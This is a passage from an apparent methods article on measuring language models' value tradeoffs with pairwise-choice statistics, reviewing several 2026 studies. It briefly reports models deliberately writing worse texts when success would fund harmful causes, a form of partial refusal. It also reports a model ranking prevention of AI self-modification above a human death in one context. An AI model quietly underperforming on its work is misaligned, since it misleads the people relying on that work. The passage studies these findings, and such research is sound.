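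The main experiments ran at temperature zero, with one answer per prompt, so the noise in this study differs from the noise in the nurse's 100 samples. Reusens and colleagues point out that the random term in their statistical model stands for unobserved variation between dilemmas, not for different answers to the same one. A large coefficient means that the formula predicts a language model's choices well, but it doesn't show how often the language model's answer would change for a particular pair of rooms. In ten further runs at a temperature of 0.7, the prices were similar on the whole, as we would expect, because the scale cancels.

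Some of the prices are imprecise. Swapping the rooms' positions lowered Llama's price for a harbour view from HK\$511 to HK\$193 and raised GPT-4o's from HK\$116 to HK\$365. The prices for club access moved much less in relative terms. A shorter description of the club roughly halved each model's price for it, and a longer description of the view nearly doubled or more than doubled each model's price for the view. Reusens and colleagues warn that hotels could manipulate such assistants this way. But the shorter description left out the breakfast and evening cocktails, and the longer one added sunsets and the boats of famous people, so part of the change may be a reasonable response to a worse club and a better view.

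The most extreme result came when Reusens and colleagues told the models that the user was a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible. They report that price alone then predicted Gemini's choices perfectly, because it consistently took the cheaper room. Because these choices are a step function of the price difference, the fit has no finite price coefficient and the prices of the other attributes can't be estimated. Comfort may still have had some weight. Room prices in the study differ by at least HK\$400 when they differ at all, so a model that would pay HK\$50 for all the comforts together would have made the same choices. Offering club access for an extra HK\$1 would distinguish that model from one that always takes the cheaper room. Pairs with equal prices would also help, since price can't determine the choice.

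The opposite persona, a user on a business trip whose company paid for everything, caused a different problem. Gemini's estimated price for club access was HK\$92,562 a night, nearly 30 times the price of the most expensive room. The ratio becomes unstable when its denominator, the price coefficient, is close to zero, as it is likely to be when someone else is paying. After the researchers added three examples in which the user had chosen the more expensive room, Gemini's price coefficient changed sign, which made the ratios meaningless. The ratio in the nurse's case would also be unstable if the number of patients hardly affected the answer. Studies should therefore publish the coefficients along with the ratio.

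### When the noise doesn't cancel

Dividing one coefficient by another removes the scale only if the scale is the same in every prompt. Suppose the researcher varies patients in one experiment and confidences in another, and longer messages in the second experiment halve the precision. The coefficient for confidences is then −0.75 instead of −1.5, and the exchange rate appears to be 1.5 patients per confidence instead of 3. Varying both attributes within the same set of prompts reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the model may also become more or less consistent as the stakes rise.

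Position effects shift the crossing point if the researcher uses only one order. If the first option had an advantage of 3 in the log-odds, the crossing point would move from 4 patients to 10 when "report" comes second. When "report" comes first, it would move to −2, so the model would favour reporting even with nobody at risk. Averaging the log-odds from both orders brings the crossing point back to 4, provided the advantage is the same at every level of stakes.

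Fair coin flips flatten the curve but don't move the crossing point, because mixing 50/50 answers into an even split leaves it even. Lapses that favor one answer can shift the crossing point too. For example, if the model answers "report" in 20% of samples whatever the stakes, it falls from 4 patients to about 3.

Values may not be linear either. A model might give more weight to the step from one patient to two than to the step from 11 to 12. If the log-odds rise with $2\ln x$ instead of $0.5x$, offsetting a further confidence that lowers the log-odds by 1.5 takes $e^{0.75} \approx 2.1$ times as many patients instead of three more, so there is no single exchange rate in patients per confidence. The researcher can compare how well the two curves predict answers at stakes left out of the fit.

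### Choices between lives, with and without reasoning

When a model reasons before answering, temperature affects the whole reasoning trace, so halving the temperature no longer doubles the coefficients. The crossing point can also move, because a different temperature may change how often the model mentions the danger. The curve therefore applies only to the temperature and reasoning mode tested.

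*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) directly compares GPT-5.4's single-letter answers with its answers after reasoning. The researchers showed the model and a sample of Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories came from 28 templates. The researchers randomly varied the person's income and age at death, and sometimes added a sentence about hardship at work. GPT-5.4 answered the same scenarios both ways. The analysis covers 29,748 human choices.

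The researchers estimate that people answered as if choosing at random 30.1% of the time, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.4 without reasoning. In their linear regression, random answers shrink every coefficient by the same percentage, so the ratios between coefficients don't change. If people and the model had identical preferences, this difference in randomness alone would make the model's coefficients about 30% larger. The model's income coefficient was 27% larger than people's, so its stronger response to income may be due almost entirely to its more consistent answers.

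The table shows GPT-5.4's coefficients relative to people's. The last two rows divide by the income coefficient, which turns a response into a valuation.

| People = 1 | GPT-5.4, single letter | GPT-5.4, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Response to income | 1.27 | 0.89 |
| Response to longevity | 1.84 | 2.02 |
| Response to hardship at work | 0.87 | 1.56 |
| Value of longevity in income | 1.45 | 2.27 |
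| Value of avoiding hardship in income | 0.69 | 1.75 |

Without reasoning, the model's valuations were within 50% of people's, and the differences could be due to chance. With reasoning, the model valued longevity at more than twice the human rate, a difference too large for chance to explain easily. Reasoning changed the model's exchange rates, and more consistent answers can't account for the change. The share of random answers fell only from 8.8% to 6.4%, which would raise every coefficient by about 3%, but the response to income fell by 30% and the response to hardship rose by nearly 80%.

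The reasoned answers nevertheless predicted individual people's choices slightly better, with a correlation of 0.36 compared with 0.33. A model can therefore get better at predicting choices while its implied tradeoffs move further from people's. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps the model focus on the most salient parts of a story, while tradeoffs between income and years of life may depend more on intuition. The prompts asked GPT-5.4 to choose as an American would, so these weights may describe its predictions about Americans rather than how it would weigh the same things when advising a user.

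The researcher should therefore measure the curve for the nurse's assistant in the mode that nurses use. If the crossing point is 4 patients when the assistant answers in one word and 9 when it reasons first, the assistant makes a different tradeoff in each mode, and the difference is not measurement noise.

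## Testing whether many choices fit one ranking

A stake curve covers one conflict between two options. If the assistant has stable weights for patient safety and confidentiality, the same weights should also explain its choices between other options. Suppose the nurse can report ($x$), talk to the colleague privately before deciding ($y$) or keep the confidence ($z$). The researcher can now sample three pairs instead of one, and a single set of weights limits which combinations of the three frequencies are possible.

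### From frequencies to scores

The Bradley–Terry model gives each option a score $u$, and the gap between two scores determines the choice probability:

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_x-u_y)}} .$$

This is the graded-gap formula from the nurse example, with the precision included in the scores. The Thurstone model is the random utility model from the discussion of indifference, with normal noise and a separate average and variance for each option's value.

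To fit either model, a program looks for the scores that make the observed answers most probable.

In the Bradley–Terry model, log-odds add up along a chain of comparisons. If the assistant chooses reporting over talking 60% of the time, and talking over keeping the confidence 60% of the time, it should choose reporting over keeping the confidence with log-odds of $0.405 + 0.405 = 0.81$, or about 69% of the time. The Thurstone model with equal variances also gives 69%. The two models differ more for lopsided choices. After two 90/10 splits, Bradley–Terry predicts 98.8% and Thurstone 99.5%.

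Any model can fit a single 60/40 split. With three options, the Bradley–Terry model predicts the split on the third pair from the splits on the other two, so the third pair tests the model. The test becomes much stricter with more options, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of scores. Fifty options have 1,225 pairs but only 49 independent score gaps.

### What a good fit shows

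Mazeika and colleagues carried out the best-known study of this kind. They wrote 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and tested 18 open and five proprietary models. The outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so the researchers sampled only some of them, using a program that repeatedly chose new pairs that looked close or included rarely compared outcomes. They then fitted a Thurstone model to the answers.

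The fitted values predicted held-out choices better in larger models. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers one outcome to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle among three random outcomes was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

A model that answered by coin flip would produce cycles in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible answer patterns for three options are cycles. A rate below 1% is therefore good evidence of order across the whole list, but weaker evidence about close choices like the nurse's. Most random triples from such a varied list are easy to rank, so a model could flip coins on 4% of triples, never produce a cycle on the rest, and still have a cycle rate of 1%.

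The accuracy figure has a similar limit, because Mazeika and colleagues first reduced each frequency to the more common answer. Suppose a model follows the ranking $xyz$ in 60% of samples and the reverse, $zyx$, in the other 40%. The more common answer then agrees with $xyz$ for every pair, so one set of scores would predict these answers with 100% accuracy, even though 40% of the samples follow the opposite ranking.

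A good fit also doesn't show that the scores measure value. If we asked a model which of two cities has more people, a single score per city would fit its answers very well, but that wouldn't show that the model prefers large cities. The wording of the question and the choice of options have to support interpreting the scores as measures of value.

### Three conditions on the frequencies

Researchers can also test the frequencies without fitting scores. Suppose the model chooses $x$ over $y$ and $y$ over $z$ at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity then requires it to choose $x$ over $z$ at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the frequency for $x$ over $z$ to be at least as high as the higher of the other two frequencies. The strong condition makes sense if all three options lie on one scale, because the gap between $x$ and $z$ then includes both of the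 smaller gaps.

A third condition allows the ranking to change between samples. In the general random utility model, the options' values can have any joint distribution, provided that ties have zero probability. Every draw then produces a ranking, so the model is equivalent to a probability distribution over rankings. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is the total probability of the rankings that place $x$ above $y$.

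A mixture of rankings can produce a cycle even though every draw is consistent. Suppose the assistant uses the rankings $xyz$, $yzx$ and $zxy$ equally often, where $x$ is reporting, $y$ is talking and $z$ is keeping the confidence. Reporting beats talking in the first and third rankings, talking beats keeping the confidence in the first and second, and keeping the confidence beats reporting in the second and third. Each of these preferences holds in two thirds of draws, so the majority choices form a cycle. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, with samples in place of voters.

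However, a mixture can't produce a stronger cycle than this one. Any single ranking can agree with at most two of the three statements "$x$ beats $y$", "$y$ beats $z$" and "$z$ beats $x$", so their probabilities can't add up to more than 2. Researchers usually write this limit as the triangle inequality:

$$P_{xy} + P_{yz} - P_{xz} \le 1 .$$

With up to five options, frequencies that satisfy this inequality for every ordered triple always fit some mixture of consistent rankings. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applied this test to human patients' choices among five items. A person's choices can change from one occasion to the next and still fit such a mixture.

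The conditions overlap only partly, as these examples show.

| $x$ over $y$ | $y$ over $z$ | $x$ over $z$ | Weak transitivity | Strong transitivity | Mixture of orderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 69% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 84% | 60% | 69% | Yes | No | Yes |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | Yes | No | No |
| 67% | 67% | 33% | No | No | Yes, at the limit |
| 70% | 70% | 30% | No | No | No |

A Thurstone model with one fixed set of average values can produce the second row. Let $x$, $y$ and $z$ have averages of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 15.5. The value of $z$ varies so much that it often exceeds the value of $x$ by chance. Strong transitivity therefore follows when the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option, but not from every random utility model.

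### Five models and seven moral principles

Wasson and colleagues tested whether five models' moral choices fit a single ranking or a mixture. Each prompt described violations of two of seven principles (physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity) and asked which was morally worse. In one vignette, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats, violating physical care; in another, an American ambassador jokes in Britain about the stupidity of Americans, violating loyalty.

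Seven principles make 21 pairs. The researchers tested each pair at six levels of severity and in two orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 choices for each model. They turned reasoning off and read each choice probability from the first token, so the results contain no sampling error.

The first test for each set was weak transitivity, which requires one ranking that agrees with the model's majority choices. The second was whether the model followed that ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair. The mixture test looked for weights on the possible rankings that would reproduce the 21 pairwise probabilities. With seven options, satisfying the triangle inequality doesn't guarantee that such weights exist, so a program listed all 5,040 rankings and searched for the weights directly.

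| Model | Sets that fit one ranking | Sets that fit it decisively | Sets that fit a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Total | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

Chance would produce far fewer than 36 transitive sets, because only 0.24% of possible patterns of 21 choices are transitive. But most of these rankings were weak, as only eight sets met the 90% standard. Wasson and colleagues conclude that one ranking usually explains transitive choices, and that there is little evidence of sampling from several rankings.

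The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models are random utility models too, so the 47 sets that don't fit a mixture don't exactly fit one set of scores with independent noise either. Their failure is therefore not evidence for a single graded scale over a mixture. The single-ranking test has a higher pass rate partly because it restricts only which answer is more common, not how common it is.

The mixture test also has no margin beyond rounding error. Probabilities of 99%, 99% and 97% fail it, because $0.99 + 0.99 - 0.97 = 1.01$. At least three of the eight decisive sets failed the test, although in each a single ranking described at least 90% of the choices on every pair. Sets like these can exceed the triangle limit by at most 10 percentage points on any three principles. Each set's distance from the nearest mixture would help in interpreting these failures, since the size of a miss greatly affects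 what it means.

### Rankings that reverse with the order of the options

When Wasson and colleagues swapped the two situations in every pair, the ranking or the violations of transitivity changed in 26 of 30 cases. GPT-5.2 accounted for three of the four stable cases and DeepSeek for the other. The ranking stayed the same in only two of these four cases. In the other two, the model violated transitivity on the same three principles in both orders.

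Some of the changes were almost complete reversals. For Grok's most severe vignettes, the two rankings were:

- Original order: liberty, physical care, fairness, sanctity, emotional care, authority, loyalty.
- Swapped order: loyalty, emotional care, authority, sanctity, fairness, physical care, liberty.

When the two situations in each prompt traded places, 20 of the 21 majority choices flipped, and only the choice between emotional care and authority stayed the same. A flip means the model picked the same position both times, so position decided nearly every majority choice in this block. Yet each set of choices still fit a single ranking, and the set with the swapped order passed all three tests. Gemini and Llama 4 also each had a block with 20 flips.

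A model could pass the transitivity test even if its choices don't depend on the content. Suppose the researcher keeps the seven principles in a fixed list and always shows the one higher on the list first. A model that always picks the first situation then produces a perfect ranking identical to the researcher's list. Transitivity is therefore poor evidence that a model ranks values unless the ranking stays the same when the presentation order changes.

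A model with one ranking can also fail the mixture test because of the order in which options are listed. Suppose the assistant's content score for reporting is 2 higher than for talking, its score for talking is 2 higher than for keeping the confidence, and being listed first adds 5 to an option's log-odds. The researcher always lists keeping the confidence before talking, and talking before reporting.

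| Choice | This order only | Both orders averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the confidence over talking | 95% | 48% |
| Talk over reporting | 95% | 48% |
| Keep the confidence over reporting | 73% | 37% |

In this order alone, the assistant seems to put keeping the confidence first, the opposite of its content ranking. The probabilities also break the triangle inequality, because $0.95 + 0.95 - 0.73 = 1.17$. Averaging the two orders restores the correct ranking and satisfies all three conditions, but makes the preferences look weaker than they are.

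### When averaging creates a ranking

Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's 12 sets, as many studies do before looking for a ranking. Four models' averages fit both a single ranking and a mixture, and all four put physical care first and loyalty last. Gemini's average fit a mixture, although none of its 12 sets did. Llama 4's average still failed both tests.

For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the model's individual sets. The article's text names GPT-5.2 instead of Gemini, but in its detailed results, GPT-5.2's averaged ranking occurs in two of that model's sets. Wasson and colleagues call the mismatch between averaged and individual rankings an aggregation artefact and describe the shared moral hierarchy as an illusion.

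Averaging can easily produce such artefacts. Averaging sets of probabilities that favour different options moves the probabilities towards 50%, where the triangle inequality is easy to satisfy. If every set fits a mixture, so does their average. Averaging can also create a cycle. Suppose one prompt gives 90%, 60% and 90% for $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$ and $x$ over $z$, and another gives 20%, 90% and 0%. Each fits a single ranking, but their averages are 55%, 75% and 45%, which form a cycle.

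But "illusion" seems too strong for part of this result. The averages combine choices across both the order of presentation and the severity of the vignettes. Averaging over order can remove a distortion, as in the table above, so a ranking that appears only afterward may reflect the content. But averaging over severity combines choices about different acts, which a model could reasonably rank differently. Testing the two orders together within each severity level would separate the two effects.

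An exact match is also a strict test with 5,040 possible rankings. The averaged rankings for DeepSeek and Grok each differ from one of that model's own sets only in the order of two neighbouring principles. The artefact is clearest for Gemini, whose average fit a mixture that no individual set supported. Even a stable averaged ranking might only reflect that some vignettes are more severe than others.

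### Evidence for several rankings

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about mixtures. It argues that a language model resembles a parliament, with several consistent rankings that each determine the answer some of the time.

They tested seven open models on four tasks with 50 items each. Two tasks, which had no factual answer, asked which of two jokes is funnier and which of two pedestrians a self-driving car should sacrifice. The pedestrians came from the Moral Machine and differed in traits such as age, profession and whether they were crossing legally. The other two asked which city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life. The researchers sampled answers repeatedly for every pair of items, using four prompts, presenting the items in both orders and labeling them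 with random letters.

Their first test measures violations of strong transitivity. They order the items by average win rate, take every group of three, and calculate how far the frequency for the outer pair falls below the higher of the other two. If the outer pair's frequency is 69% and the other two are 84% and 60%, the shortfall is 15 percentage points. Sampling noise produces some shortfall even when the true probabilities satisfy the condition. To allow for this, they fit a curve in which an item's chance of winning can only rise with its lead in average win rate, simulate 1,000 datasets from it, and compare the simulated shortfalls with the observed ones.

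The observed shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones in nearly all combinations of model and task. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

To check whether the prompts caused this, Chawla and colleagues repeated the test for each of the eight combinations of prompt and order. Every test was significant at the 5% level. On the Moral Machine items, the median excess shortfall ranged from 2.6 percentage points for GPT-OSS 20B to 9.2 for OLMo 3 7B. Even a very small excess can be significant here, since Qwen 3.6 35B also failed the test on city populations with an excess of only 0.02 points.

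These controls don't fully rule out position effects. Within one order, the same item of each pair always comes first, and under that condition the assistant in the earlier example violates strong transitivity, because 73% is below 95%. The main analysis combines both orders, which removes a constant position effect, but it also combines the four prompts. Averaging the two orders separately for each prompt would remove that effect without combining the prompts.

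The conclusion is also broader than the test supports. Chawla and colleagues say that all random utility models satisfy strong transitivity, and they list Mazeika and colleagues' model among those that assume identically distributed noise. But that model gives each outcome its own variance, so it can produce shortfalls like the one in the 84–60–69 example, though not a true majority cycle like the one with the athlete, the executive and the old woman. Clear majority cycles would therefore be better evidence against a single set of average values than the mean shortfall.

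### How many rankings?

To explain the violations, Chawla and colleagues fit a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models with a coin-flip term. Let $\pi_k$ be the weight of component $k$, $u_{xk}$ the score it gives to option $x$, and $\alpha_k$ the chance that it flips a fair coin instead of using the scores. The choice probability is

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + \frac{1-\alpha_k}{1+e^{-(u_{xk}-u_{yk})}}\right].$$

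They summarise the weights as an effective number of components:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_k \pi_k \ln \pi_k\right).$$

This number is 1 when one component has all the weight and 5 when five components share it equally. It would be 1.96 if the nurse's assistant used one ranking 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. The table shows the estimates for the Moral Machine items.

| Source of the choices | Effective number of components |
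|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 |
| Human participants, pooled | 2.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 |

The largest component of the human choices had a weight of 59% and favored children and pregnant women. A second had a weight of 26% and favored doctors, executives and others of high status. Gemma 4's single ranking resembled the first, with a rank correlation of 0.68. Gemma 3's components matched neither human component.

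These counts aren't equally reliable. The fitting procedure didn't converge properly for Qwen 2.5. DeepSeek-R1's 4.89 is almost the maximum of five that the statistical model allows, so it may mean that five components were too few to describe the choices rather than that there are five distinct moral views. The method also became less accurate at five components in simulations with known answers.

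To check that the extra components weren't just fitting noise, Chawla and colleagues held out all answers for a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most cases, the mixture predicted at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model, with or without coin flips. The gains were largest on the Moral Machine and half-life tasks. This is good evidence that one set of scores with identical noise leaves out real structure, but it doesn't show that the missing structure is a set of rankings, because the comparison didn't include alternatives such as correlated noise or separate variances. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish correlated noise from multiple rankings.

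The mixture model fitted to Gemma 4's choices on the Moral Machine items has a single component, which implies strong transitivity. But the choices fail the strong-transitivity test under every prompt and order, so something other than a mixture must explain the violations.

The factual tasks also make it harder to read the components as values. On city populations, OLMo 3 had an effective count of 4.86 components, and DeepSeek-R1 had 2.99. Two of DeepSeek-R1's components placed Denver third among the 50 cities, while the largest placed it 41st. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, but they interpret the moral components as different systems of value. The same statistical pattern supports both readings, so we can't distinguish several systems of value from confusion about particular items by counting components.

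### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The two studies mostly tested different claims. Wasson and colleagues found that usually no mixture reproduces a model's probabilities exactly. Chawla and colleagues found that a few components often predict choices better than one does. Both findings can be true of the same model. Every component in the second study is a random utility model, so the mixture satisfies the triangle inequality. It can't exactly fit a set that fails the first study's mixture test, but it could still come closer than a single set of scores.

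The measurements also differ, but less than they seem to. For a one-token answer at a temperature of 1, repeated sampling estimates the same probability that Wasson and colleagues read directly. The more important difference is probably that Wasson and colleagues turned reasoning off, while Chawla and colleagues sampled some models' answers after a reasoning trace. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, which both reason before they answer, have the two highest counts on the Moral Machine items.

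A model that writes a reasoning trace before answering could literally use different rankings in different runs. One trace might favor protecting the young early on, and another might favor protecting people who obey the law. When a model answers in one token, the answer is the only random draw, so no earlier event can select a ranking for that run. A mixture of rankings can still describe the answer probabilities, and Chawla and colleagues claim only that models behave as if they had several orderings. Reasoning can't fully explain why several rankings are needed, because Gemma 3's answers, for instance, also needed about two components.

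The two studies also used different items. Wasson and colleagues compared seven vignettes at a time, each with its own story, while the Moral Machine items are 50 combinations of a few traits. No model appears in both studies, so we can't yet tell how much of the disagreement comes from the models, the items or the methods.

### An experiment that could decide

A direct comparison would test the same open models on the same items, with and without reasoning. Five options for the nurse would be enough, because the triangle inequality is a complete test of the mixture hypothesis for five options. The researcher would sample all ten pairs in both orders, correct for position, and calculate intervals for every triangle. A clear violation would rule out every mixture of orderings, including those produced by adding independent noise to a single set of scores.

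Even if no triangle fails, pairwise choices alone may not identify the cause. Suppose an assistant has one firm ranking, $xyz$, but flips a coin in 80% of samples. It then chooses the higher-ranked option 60% of the time on every pair. An assistant that follows $xyz$ in 60% of samples and $zyx$ in the other 40% has the same frequencies. Asking each assistant to choose the best of all three options distinguishes them.

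| Explanation | $x$ over $y$ | $y$ over $z$ | $x$ over $z$ | Best of three: $x$, $y$, $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One graded scale | 60% | 60% | 69% | 47%, 32%, 21% |
| One firm ranking with coin flips | 60% | 60% | 60% | 47%, 27%, 27% |
| Two opposite firm rankings | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60%, 0%, 40% |

Under the two opposite rankings, the assistant never chooses to talk to the colleague, because that option comes second in both. Under the other two explanations, it would choose that option at least 27% of the time, so 100 samples would be enough to distinguish them from the opposite rankings. This prediction assumes that adding a third option doesn't change how the assistant compares the first two, but Buchanan and Foster found such changes in models that chose between portfolios. The researcher should therefore also ask for a complete ranking in some samples and check whether the order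 of each pair matches the assistant's separate choices.

For a model that reasons, the researcher can test the rankings more directly by reusing the openings of its traces. One opening might focus on the danger to patients and another on the nurse's trust. The researcher adds each opening to the prompts for all ten pairs and samples the rest of the trace and the answer. If the opening determines the ranking, each opening should lead to nearly unanimous choices that fit one ranking across all the pairs, and different openings should lead to different rankings. If the choices after each opening are still close to 60/40, the opening hasn't fixed a ranking, and the variation must come from later in the trace or from the final answer.

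## Checking the estimated weight against other behaviour and internal activity

Suppose the assistant's choices fit one ranking, and varying the stakes shows that one broken confidence offsets three endangered patients. All of this evidence comes from asking the assistant to pick between listed options in imagined dilemmas. Predicting held-out answers to the same kind of question is a weak test, because the estimated weight would pass even if it reflected a habit limited to such questions. Three harder tests are whether the weight predicts what the assistant does in other formats, whether it stays the same when the assistant is doing a different job, and whether it matches a signal inside the network that drives the choice.

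### Forecasting choices in new formats

For a fair forecast, the researcher fixes the curve before collecting new answers. With one confidence at stake, the earlier curve of $-2 + 0.5x$ predicts that the assistant reports 27% of the time for two patients and 88% for eight. The researcher then asks the nurse's question without listing options, or gives the assistant access to the hospital's reporting form and records whether it files a report. If the share of reports again rises from about 27% to about 88%, the weight has predictive validity, meaning it predicts behaviour it wasn't fitted to.

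A failed forecast can also be informative. If the share still rises with the number of patients but is lower throughout, the new format may have reduced the model's tendency to report by a constant amount, and the exchange rate could still hold. If the number of patients makes no difference, the weight doesn't apply in that format.

Mazeika and colleagues tested their fitted values on free-text questions, such as which painting from a particular museum a model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted value more than 60% of the time. That is some evidence of predictive validity, but if a model always chose the most famous painting, its free-text answers would match its fitted values without it weighing anything. The choice is also still hypothetical.

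In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether fitted values affect how well a model does a task. They had seven language models choose between outcomes in four domains (religions, animal species, countries and political policies). The outcomes in the first three were numbers of lives saved, for example 1,000 people from a named country. They fitted a separate Thurstone model for each language model and domain. The 28 fits predicted between 88.9% and 100% of held-out choices, averaging 94.4%.

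The same models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese texts into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's text won. In each of 8,400 comparisons, a model wrote one text with an outcome from the top third of its own ranking at stake and another with an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models, which were not shown the outcomes, judged which text was better.

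Zhou and Ackerman also checked that the models could write better or worse on these tasks when something else in the prompt changed. The table shows how often the first version in each comparison won, excluding ties.

| Comparison | First version wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plea for a strong effort or no plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
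| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The fitted values predicted about 94% of choices but had no detectable effect on the quality of the work. The upper end of the interval is an advantage of 3.6 percentage points over chance, less than a seventh of the advantage from the plea for effort. Incident reports were 66 words longer on average with the plea, but less than two words longer with a high-ranked outcome.

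None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear benefit from high-ranked outcomes, but this result is weaker evidence than the average. Each combination had at most 300 comparisons, so after correction for 28 tests, only a win rate of about 59% or higher would have counted as a clear benefit.

Several other explanations for the null result look unlikely. Larger gaps between the two fitted values didn't raise the win rate, and letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference. The plea improved the models' work, so they weren't already doing their best.

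However, the models wrote worse texts when success would fund a harmful cause, so a task's consequences can affect how well a model does it. Zhou and Ackerman chose these causes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, not based on the fitted rankings. The drop in quality may reflect a trained reluctance to help with harm, similar to a partial refusal. It may also mean that strongly disliked outcomes do discourage a model, and that the outcomes in the main experiment weren't bad enough to have this effect.

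### Does a preference have to motivate?

One reply is that a preference need not act as an incentive. A translator may prefer one charity to another and still translate equally well whichever one benefits. We would also want an assistant to write a good essay regardless of which country's patients the sponsor helps. On this view, a preference is a tendency to choose one outcome over another when offered both, while the experiment tests whether the outcome affects the quality of the model's work.

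I think the reply succeeds against Zhou and Ackerman's broadest conclusion, that coherent choices are no evidence that preferences affect behaviour in other contexts. They also cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their patterns of refusal, but that the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Advice is much closer to the nurse's case than essay quality is.

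But the reply also limits what a researcher can claim. If fitted values predict only what a model picks when asked to, they don't show that the model has goals it would work towards. For the nurse's assistant, the weight should predict decisions that involve the same tradeoff, such as whether it files the report. An incentive test would check whether the assistant writes a better summary when the reward is extra protection for patients. Failing this test wouldn't refute a weight that correctly predicted those decisions.

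### The same choice in different contexts

A weight estimated in a plain question-and-answer prompt may also change when the model is given a different task. Trhlik and colleagues tested this by embedding pairwise choices in five deployment contexts: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a script for a video diary, and a neutral prompt with only the question. They added one line before the options to introduce the context and one line after the options to tell the model to reason within it. They tested five models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

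In the experiment on country rankings, 37% of the tests comparing two contexts found a significant difference. The figure for Llama 3.3 70B was also 37%. It was 10% when the researchers only paraphrased the prompts and, as mentioned earlier, 5% when they changed the temperature. These percentages can be compared fairly because all the tests can miss changes in close choices in the same way.

A second experiment repeated the work of Mazeika and colleagues with 50 outcomes about human lives, money, animals, AI agency, world events and the model itself. Each model compared every pair ten times in each order and context, for a total of 122,500 answers. The researchers fitted a separate Thurstone model for each context and set the value of "no change" to zero in each.

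The overall ranking of outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Some of these changes matter for safety. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was asked about one death in each of seven world regions. When writing a school essay, it ranked "preventing AI self-modification" above preventing the death for six of the regions, but it did so for none in the Reddit, news and neutral contexts.

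Trhlik and colleagues also calculated an exchange rate for each pair of outcomes by dividing one outcome's fitted value by the other's. For the median pair, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. If the nurse's tradeoff varied this much, one confidence could offset three patients in one context and more than seven in another.

That figure probably overstates the effect of context. The highest of five noisy estimates would exceed the lowest even if context had no effect, so a fair baseline would apply the same calculation to five repeats within one context. As with the hotel prices, denominators close to zero probably explain some of the largest shifts, such as a factor of at least 155 for the top 5% of pairs in Mistral Small 4. Two contexts typically differed by a factor of 1.55.

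### One set of weights or several?

A model's choices can change between contexts even if its value weights stay the same. Suppose the researcher varies the number of patients $x$ and the number of confidences $y$ in four contexts and gets the curves below, which are invented for illustration. The third column gives the share of "report" answers when five patients and one confidence are at stake.

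| Context | Log-odds of "report" | "Report" | Patients per confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to the nurse | $-0.5 + 0.5x - 1.5y$ | 62% | 3 |
| Newspaper column | $-1.5 + 0.5x - 1.5y$ | 38% | 3 |
| School essay | $-0.25 + 0.25x - 0.75y$ | 56% | 3 |
| Hospital policy | $-0.5 + 0.5x - 3y$ | 27% | 6 |

The newspaper column adds a constant lean towards silence, and the school essay halves the precision. Only the hospital policy changes the tradeoff, although the majority answer also changes in the newspaper column. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by counting significant differences in choices or ranks, so they have to fit the whole curve in each context.

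The results of Trhlik and colleagues are evidence against a single precise exchange rate for each model, but not against broadly stable values. The correlation of 0.96 is high partly because the list includes outcomes as far apart as a cure for Alzheimer's disease and nuclear war. Within the category of human life, the average correlation between the two most different contexts was only 0.71. A close tradeoff such as the nurse's is more like the comparisons within a category, so its exchange rate should be stated for a specific context.

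The neutral prompt doesn't reveal the model's "real" weights either. Only the Reddit context produced rankings that differed more from those in the other contexts. Most users give an assistant some task, so its answers to a dilemma presented without one may not predict well what it does for them.

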